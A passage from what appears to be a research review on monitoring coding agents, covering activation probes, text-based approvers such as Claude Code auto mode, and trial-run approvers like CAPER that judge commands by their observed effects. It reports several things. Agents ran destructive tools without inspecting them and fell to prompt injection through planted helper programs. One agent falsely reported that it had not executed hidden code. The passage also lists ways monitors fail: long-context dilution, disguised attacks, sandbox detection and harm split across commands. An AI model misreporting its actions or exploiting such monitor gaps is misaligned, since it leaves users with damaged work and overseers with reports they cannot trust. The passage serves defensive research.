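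The probe was trained on pairs of Python functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw fixed. The training pairs covered four types of flaw, including SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into ordinary input. The test used 147 real flaws of other types, each fixed by changing a single function. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each method rated the flawed version as more dangerous. For the prompted reviewers, the rating is the probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the code is vulnerable.

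| Reviewer | Probe | Direct question | Question with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.2 | 43.8 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.2 | 49.0 | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 60.8 | 33.6 | 44.7 |
| Devstral-Small | 66.9 | 48.6 | 53.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 63.4 | 50.3 | 56.2 |

The written answers were even less useful, because the reviewers gave the same verdict on both versions in 72 to 97 percent of cases. The probe's advantage over prompting with reasoning is small and statistically clear only for DeepSeek-Coder. Ties count as errors for the prompted reviewers, which may partly explain the scores below 50. The reviewers were fairly small models, and stronger ones might answer much better.

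Choosing between a flawed function and its fix is easier than the real job, in which the reviewer has only one version and must decide whether to flag it. Wiryadi has not yet set a threshold for flagging. The reviewer's activations also do not record what the coding agent computed, so this method can help an approver but cannot show whether the agent represented the danger.

Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) probed the models that write the code in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*. They made tiny changes to programming prompts, such as a typo, and tested whether the resulting code still worked and was secure. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" led DeepSeek-Coder to omit a safety check from a function that unpacks archives. The function could then write files outside the destination folder if an archive contained an entry name such as `../../etc/passwd`.

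This is a potential incidental effect, because the user asked only to unpack the archive into one folder. The function is harmless with an ordinary archive, so any harm depends on an input that does not exist when the model writes the code.

The researchers trained a separate probe for each combination of model, programming language and type of flaw. Each probe used the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. The average AUROC was 0.753 for missing input checks and 0.674 for flaws that consist of one local choice, such as a weak encryption method. Because each probe compared versions of essentially the same task, differences in difficulty between tasks cannot explain its score. But each probe was also tested on versions of a prompt it had trained on, so these results do not show that it would work on a new task.

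### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that this research informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini. The probes in the paper target harmful user requests rather than unwanted effects of the model's own commands, but the engineering problems, particularly long inputs, are also relevant to coding agents.

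A simple probe scores every token and takes the average. Suppose that 20 tokens of a malicious request score 5 each and all other tokens score −0.1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 0.92, well above zero. If the same request comes with 900,000 tokens of harmless code, the average is about −0.1 and the request disappears. Google's preferred probe instead uses the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, along with other improvements. The error rates in percent were:

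| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Google's preferred probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 |

Taking a maximum can cause false alarms, because a longer prompt offers more chances for a harmless passage to score highly. One such design missed no long attacks but flagged 82 percent of the harmless long prompts. A coding agent's context also grows with every file and command output it reads, so results from short sessions may be a poor guide to long ones. Sarfati's probe avoids the averaging problem by reading a single token, but the activations at that token could still change as the session grows.

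Kramár and colleagues also combined the two kinds of classifier. The probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. When the probe passed on about 8 percent of prompts, the combination had a lower error rate than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty in this comparison was large. An approver could use the same arrangement to review an agent's commands, but it would not stop a determined attacker. The preferred probe missed 42 percent of attacks that another model had disguised in a story, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21 percent of them.

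### Labels from executed actions

No published probe appears to use observed network calls or deletions as labels. Sarfati's file comparison counts deleted files but combines them with overwrites in one label.

The nearest example is Gao (2026), *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, which also uses AgentDojo. Gao recorded a Qwen model's activations just after it read a tool result containing an attacker's instructions. The model then attempted each task ten times, and the label for each attempt was whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal in the simulated environment. These labels are observed outcomes, but they cover only attacks, not accidents.

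The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but when Gao set the threshold to allow false alarms in at most 5 percent of tasks, the probe caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent had carried out the attack at least once. Both results are possible together. For example, if 5 percent of harmless cases score higher than every harmful case, and every harmful case scores higher than the remaining 95 percent, the AUROC is 0.95, yet a threshold that flags only 5 percent of harmless cases catches no harmful ones. The true detection rate remains uncertain because there were only 38 positive tasks, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance.

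*SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark, runs coding agents in isolated copies of projects and logs how each command changes the files. In one task, a tool for moving files makes a limited change, while a tool for reclaiming space deletes a shared cache folder. These logs could provide labels for training a probe to detect deletions, but the probe might learn only which tool causes which effect. Running the same tool in workspaces where it deletes different things would prevent that.

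Network calls would be harder to label. The benchmark's containers have no network connection, and its harness intercepts only some families of network commands. A researcher could record that an agent tried to use one of these commands, but not what a server would have received.

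## Commands whose effects are hidden from the agent and its approver

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove a project's build files and compile the project again, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The first half runs the `clean` entry in the project's build file, the Makefile. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, compare two workspaces where that entry differs. In simplified form:

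```
workspace A                 workspace B
clean:                      clean:
    rm -rf src .git             rm -rf build
```

In workspace B, the command deletes build files that the second half will recreate. In workspace A, it deletes the source code and the project's history. The request and the command are the same in both, so an approver who reads only those has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

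An agent that has not opened the Makefile has no reason to either. If the session's text is the same in A and B, the model's activations are also the same, so no probe could tell the two workspaces apart. At most, the model could represent that `make clean` sometimes deletes the wrong thing.

### What the agent could have found out

The agent in workspace A could have learned what would happen by opening the Makefile, or by running `make -n clean`, which prints the commands without running them. Other effects are harder to discover:

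| Where the information is | What the agent would have to do |
|---|---|
| Already in the session's text | Nothing |
| In a readable file | Open it, and any files it calls |
| In a compiled program | Decompile it, or try it on a copy |
| On a remote server, or decided by chance | Run the command |

An agent that runs `make` without opening the Makefile may be able to predict what the commands in it do, but it made the mistake of not reading them. When a script downloads its instructions from a server as it runs, even a careful reader cannot know the effects in advance, though the agent could ask the user or decline to run it.

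### Eleven projects with hidden damage

*Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which contains the study of 290 public reports, also tested agents on 11 tiny projects of 10 to 41 lines of code. In each, the user asks for a routine job and the project's own tool does something destructive along the way. The researchers varied how hard the damage was to see:

| Where the destructive code is | Tasks | Example |
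|---|---|---|
| One readable script | 3 | Deployment deletes the source folder after copying it |
| A Makefile that calls a script | 3 | Setup resets configuration files |
| A chain of three or more steps | 2 | Packaging deletes the source code |
| A compiled program without its source | 3 | A code checker deletes source files |

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other, it decompiled the program and asked the user before continuing. GitHub's Copilot, with the same model, also let it happen in 10 tasks. The exception was a packaging task, where it read the scripts first and caught the problem. Gemini's agent caused damage in nine tasks and failed to run the command in the other two. Codex asked the user every time, but only because its sandbox had blocked the command. Its request showed the command but not its effects, so a user would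 have had little reason to refuse.

Neither Claude Code nor Copilot caught the damage in any of the three readable scripts, apparently because neither treated the scripts as needing inspection. Both could read code well enough to catch the damage in a harder case.

The researchers then ran Claude Code on YoloFS, their filesystem, which holds changes for the user to review. After each command, the agent received a list of the files the command had created, changed or deleted, and it could return to an earlier state. The agent noticed and undid the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks, although the prompt did not tell it to look for damage. In one task, it saw that a formatting tool had rewritten two source files and deleted two documents, and it restored them before reading the script. In another, it remarked that deleting files "seems unusual for a linting tool" (a program that checks code for mistakes).

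The model could therefore recognize these effects as damage once it saw them. It wrote the remark about the linter after seeing the deletion, so the remark doesn't show that it had predicted a different result, or any result, beforehand.

In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. It noted that the deployment script had deleted the source folder and treated this as normal for a deployment. When a setup script overwrote two configuration files, the agent called the new contents "safe and expected for a dependency installation". When a third tool reset the settings, the agent took the reset for a repair.

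### A trial run before approval

YoloFS leaves the first judgment to the agent that proposed the command. Wu and colleagues built a system, CAPER, that gives the judgment to a separate approver, which decides before the agent sees any result. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and, in this case, no network connection. For every shell command, CAPER does the following:

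1. It takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command and records the files it touches, the processes it starts and the connections it attempts. It holds back the output.
3. It condenses the recording into a short effects report.
4. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads the user's task, the session so far, the command and the report, and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the approver allows the command, CAPER keeps the changes and passes the output to the agent. If not, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

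An allowed command runs only once, so the approved file changes are the ones it made. This avoids the differences that usually arise between a dry run and the real run.

The report lists lasting file changes, attempted connections, output, and reads of protected files such as stored passwords. For small text files, it also includes the altered lines. In one test, the agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, which was supposed to check the project's dependencies. The report showed that the script read `.env`, a file that usually holds credentials, and then tried to connect to three addresses. None of this was evident from the command's text. The approver blocked the command because these actions had no place in a dependency check.

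### Safe twins

Wu and colleagues took 13 projects from the YoloFS code repository and rewrote each project's tool to delete or overwrite one protected file that the request does not mention. They packaged the tool as a readable script, a Makefile that calls a script, a longer chain or a compiled program, which produced 102 dangerous tasks. A test also needs harmless commands that look just like the harmful ones, because an approver could otherwise prevent all harm by blocking everything.

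Each dangerous task has a safe twin, with the same files, request and command but a harmless tool. In one pair, the request is "Deploy the project to the staging directory by running ./run.sh." The core of the script, slightly simplified, is:

```
mkdir -p staging
printf 'generated\n' > staging/app.js
printf '// removed\n' > src/app.js       (dangerous version only)
```

The second line does what the user asked. The third replaces the source code with a comment, which is an incidental effect. The researchers ran every tool to confirm that the dangerous versions caused damage and the twins did not.

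Safe twins could also supply the matched control missing from Sarfati's study of file overwrites. Most of Wu and colleagues' experiments used GLM-5.3-Flash, the model Sarfati probed, as the agent. After the agent reads `run.sh`, its context in the dangerous version differs by one line from its context in the safe twin, while the request, the aim and the next command are the same. If a probe applied just before the `./run.sh` command scored the dangerous version higher, the agent's intention could not explain the difference. The wording of the extra line still might, so researchers would need a third version in which that line is present but never runs, for example as a comment.

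### Whether agents look before they act

Without an approver, GLM-5.3-Flash caused the harm in 71.6 percent of the dangerous tasks. How well the tool concealed it made little difference:

| Where the harmful code is | Tasks | Tasks that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Readable script | 26 | 65.4% |
| Makefile and script | 26 | 80.8% |
| Chain of scripts | 26 | 69.2% |
| Compiled program | 24 | 70.8% |

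Seventeen tasks ended in harm at both the first and last levels. If the agent had usually read the script and acted on what it found, the first level should have had far fewer. The agent must often have run the script without reading it, or read it and run it anyway, and the harm rates don't show which. With groups this small, a readable script could still have lowered the true rate by as much as 30 percentage points.

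The request also specified the command to run. People told to run a deployment script seldom read it first, and an agent that inspected every script would be slow. The result is therefore weak evidence about what the agent would do with a tool it chose itself.

Other models more often inspect a program before running it. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on office tasks in finance, consulting and law, in workspaces where an attacker had planted instructions or programs. In one set of 15 tasks, the user asks the agent to run a helper program that the attacker has replaced with a harmful one. The attack succeeded 84 percent of the time on average. It succeeded in 2 of the 15 tasks against Claude Opus 5, 14 against GLM-5.3-Flash and all 15 against GPT-6 Astra.

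Across the experiments with planted programs, readable Python scripts succeeded least often, because agents could read the code and refuse to run it. Success rates were nearly flat in Wu and colleagues' results. The choice of model may partly explain the difference, since GLM-5.3-Flash seldom refused in either study. Yang and colleagues' helpers were also easier to recognize as harmful. One was supposed to calculate a company's cash position but contained no financial calculation and forwarded a security code by email, whereas Wu and colleagues' tools do the requested job and add one harmful step.

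Inspecting a program helps only if the agent waits for the result before running the program. One of the two successful attacks on Opus 5 involved a compiled Python helper for comparing the prices of electric-vehicle parts. Opus 5 wrote that it would run the helper and "simultaneously disassemble" it to check its logic, then issued both calls in the same message. By the time Opus 5 reported "something alarming" in the disassembled code, the helper had already downloaded and run a script from the internet.

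Opus 5 wrote the command before the helper's code was in its context, so it could have had at most a general sense that the program was risky. A harness could have made the check useful by returning the disassembled code before accepting a command to run the file.

In another task, GPT-6 Astra tried to read a compiled helper as text, got an error and ran the program in its next step. Sonnet 5 ran a helper before reading its source. It then warned the user about hidden code that forwarded an email. Its final answer said that it had not executed that code, but the mailbox contained the forwarded email. Like the apologies after accidental deletions, this answer is poor evidence of what the agent did or expected.

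### Predicted against observed effects

An approver could avoid the trial run by having a model predict the effects from the code. Wu and colleagues tested this on their 102 pairs. Before each command ran, GPT-5.6 Luna read the command and the files it referred to, following references up to three levels deep, and predicted what would change. The approver then received the prediction in place of the effects report. The table compares this with other kinds of information, using the same approver model:

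| What the approver reads | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full session and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Session, command and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Session, command and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Predictions prevented harm at least as well as observations did. The rates of 3.9 and 7.8 percent represent four and eight tasks, too few to rank the two methods. But the approver blocked 63 of the 102 safe twins when it had predictions, compared with one when it had observations.

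Users would soon switch off an approver that blocked six in ten harmless tasks. The share blocked would probably be lower in everyday work, because ordinary commands are less suspicious than an unfamiliar tool.

Missing information explains some of the false blocks. The predicting model could not read compiled programs, and the approver blocked all 24 of their safe twins. However, the approver also blocked 46 percent of the twins whose tool was a single script, which the predicting model could read in full. Wu and colleagues explain that a prediction leaves the approver uncertain. Strong models do well at predicting what short functions return, so the predictions may have been accurate and the approver may have given them too little weight. Comparing each prediction with the recorded changes would show whether this is so.

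A monitor that probes a model's activations might recover the effects the model predicts a command will have, but those predictions could be wrong if the model has made errors about the workspace. An approver would need to know how often the predictions are right before relying on them to approve commands.

The approver must still be able to judge the observed effects. With a weaker approver model, showing it these effects cut the share of blocked twins from 53.9 to 4.9 percent but raised harm from 25.5 to 33.3 percent. When Wu and colleagues removed the altered lines from the report of effects, the number of harmful overwrites rose from 3 to 10, because an overwritten file then appeared only as a file whose size had changed.

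Oddly, the last row of the table shows that the approver did better without the session than with it. The session may contain talk that makes a harmful change seem reasonable. Leaving it out works in this benchmark because the damage is always something no user would want, such as replacing source code with a comment. It would not work for deletions that a user might have requested.

### Approvers that read only text

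Wu and colleagues also tested existing approvers that decide from text. The table gives their results on the paired tasks and on 682 tasks from *SABER*, the benchmark that logs how an agent's commands change a project:

| Approver | Information it uses | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked | SABER tasks that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.6% | – | 19.7% |
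| CARE | Command, checked mainly by rules | 69.6% | 2.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | Request and command | 67.6% | 0.0% | 16.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Request and command | 62.7% | 15.7% | 18.6% |
| TS-Guard | Request, history and command | 94.1% | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | User messages and tool calls | 62.7% | 3.9% | 14.8% |
| CAPER | Session, command and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% | 6.7% |

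The text-based approvers barely distinguished dangerous tasks from their harmless twins. TS-Guard blocked the damaging command in 8.8 percent of dangerous tasks and the matching harmless command in the same percentage of twins. Auto mode did so in 3.9 percent of each. A stricter threshold would not help, because it would block more harmless commands as well as more damaging ones.

Tasks with TS-Guard as the approver ended in harm more often than tasks with no approver, even though TS-Guard blocked 39 percent of all commands. If many of the blocked commands were attempts to inspect the tool, blocking them would have removed the agent's chance to spot the damage.

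The gap between CAPER and the others is smaller on SABER, whose full set of 716 tasks covers three kinds of danger. In the first, a project file contains an attacker's instructions. In the second, the agent can choose between a safe and a risky way to do the job, such as adjusting a database or resetting it. In the third, the workspace contains a warning, such as a note that the database is the live one. Text alone is often enough to recognize these dangers.

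In the June paper on SABER, the best of 13 models caused harm in more than 54 percent of tasks. Wu and colleagues report 19.7 percent for a newer model, GLM-5.3-Flash, using a corrected scoring method that no longer counts a search for the word `scp` as running the file-copying program of that name. Under the original scoring, the figure would be 22.9 percent, so the correction explains little of the difference.

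YoloFS did worse than CAPER in Wu and colleagues' tests. With GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, 35.3 percent of the 102 dangerous tasks ended in harm. The agent undid changes in 66 tasks, and only 3 of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 tasks in which it undid nothing. These figures describe the state that the agent would have handed to the user, who could still have rejected the changes.

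### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode is the most widely documented text-based approver. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads and edits inside the project skip review, while shell commands and most other actions go to a classifier. A fast first stage flags doubtful actions, and a second stage reasons about them. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left these out so that neither the agent's arguments nor an attacker's text could influence the decision.

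This protection has a drawback when effects are hidden. If the agent wrote a script itself, the classifier receives the script's text in the earlier tool call. If the script came with the project and the agent opened it with `cat run.sh`, the classifier receives that command but not the script's contents.

Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions. The classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent.

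In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) does not clearly authorize overwriting the shared history. A trial run would not have prevented these mistakes, because it shows what a command changes, not whether the user agreed to it.

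Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, and auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. After 50 or more prompts, the testers' refusal rate was about 5 percent. This is good evidence that people stop reading prompts, though the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. The danger was also visible in the command's text, so the study does not show how people or the classifier would handle a harmless-looking `make clean`.

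The comparison by Wu and colleagues has the opposite weakness because it tests auto mode's design rather than the product as Anthropic ships it. They ran auto mode's rules and classifier prompt inside Claude Code, but with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. In this setup, replacing the built-in classifier with CAPER reduced harm from 62.7 to 6.9 percent on the paired tasks and from 14.8 to 10.0 percent on SABER.

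Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode with Anthropic's models on deliberately ambiguous requests, and 81.0 percent of the unsafe actions got through. Some of these were file edits that the classifier never reviewed. The researchers caution that their rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 17 percent, which comes from ordinary work.

Anthropic has since given the classifier some information about the workspace. Before a git command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives information about which files have changed, and before an upload it checks whether the destination is public. These checks let auto mode assess some effects of a command instead of relying only on its text. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

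### Cost and delay

A trial run takes less time than the approver's decision. In Wu and colleagues' SABER tests, the sandbox added about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The approver took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision, about the same as without the effects report. The median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw recording. Model fees were 1.9 cents per task, compared with 1.7 cents for the same approver without the report and 0.6 cents with no approver.

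Snapshots can slow an agent much more when the system copies the whole environment each time. *Planarian* (2026), a system for saving and restoring an agent's state, took a snapshot after every tool call and added 1 percent to the running time of a set of terminal tasks, while full snapshots added 20 percent. On software build tasks, *Planarian* added under 3 percent and full snapshots added 59 percent.

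CAPER also lowered the share of SABER tasks that the agent completed safely, from 57.4 percent without an approver to 48.6 percent. More tasks ended with the agent declining or asking the user, so the total share of safe outcomes hardly changed. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many of those tasks the agent should have refused.

Blocking a command can also lead the agent to a better way of doing the job. In one task, the user asked for `make migrate`, which updated a database but also dropped three of its tables. The agent read the Makefile and issued the command anyway. CAPER's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

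That evidence was partly luck. The file shrank because the command had also compacted the database. In common file-based databases, dropping a table usually leaves empty space in the file, so without the compaction the report might have shown only that the database had changed. Compacting a database without deleting anything can also shrink it, which could cause a false alarm.

### Effects that a rollback cannot undo

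Restoring a snapshot brings back deleted files, but it can't take back a password that a script has already sent to a stranger. YoloFS therefore asks the user before a program reads a sensitive file, instead of offering to undo the read afterwards.

CAPER cuts off the network during the trial run and reports the attempted connections. This stops data from leaving, but a program that needs a reply from a server will fail or take a different path, so the report will describe a different run from the one that would happen with network access. Wu and colleagues suggest sending the traffic to a program that records it and returns placeholder replies. *ShellVis* (2026), a tool that shows programmers what a shell script does as they write it, proposes a similar approach. File changes can be simulated accurately, but for a network request, the tool would pause the script, show the request and let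 the user type in the expected reply. The same problem arises with changes to running programs and with print jobs.

*Cordon* (2026) makes this division a rule. It groups an agent's actions into a transaction, a set of changes that take effect together or not at all. The system can roll back local files at any time. It holds outgoing actions until it has checked the whole transaction, and after their release it can only log them or try to compensate for them. In simplified form:

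```
commit allowed  ⇒  transaction is valid
                   and outgoing actions are still on hold
                   and local changes are still recoverable
```

A trial run that blocks network requests cannot show what those requests would do to the system that receives them. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database sent one request to the hosting company. Such a run would have recorded an attempt to contact that company, and perhaps the text of the request, but only the hosting company's systems could have shown that the volume held customer data and that its backups would be deleted with it.

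A trial run also misses some local effects that happen later, such as those of a script that a command installs to run at the next commit. A program can also run harmlessly when it detects a sandbox. CAPER's approver has instructions to look for delayed behavior, but neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to the system. An attacker could also split a harmful change across several commands that each look harmless, so the approver would have to judge their combined effect.
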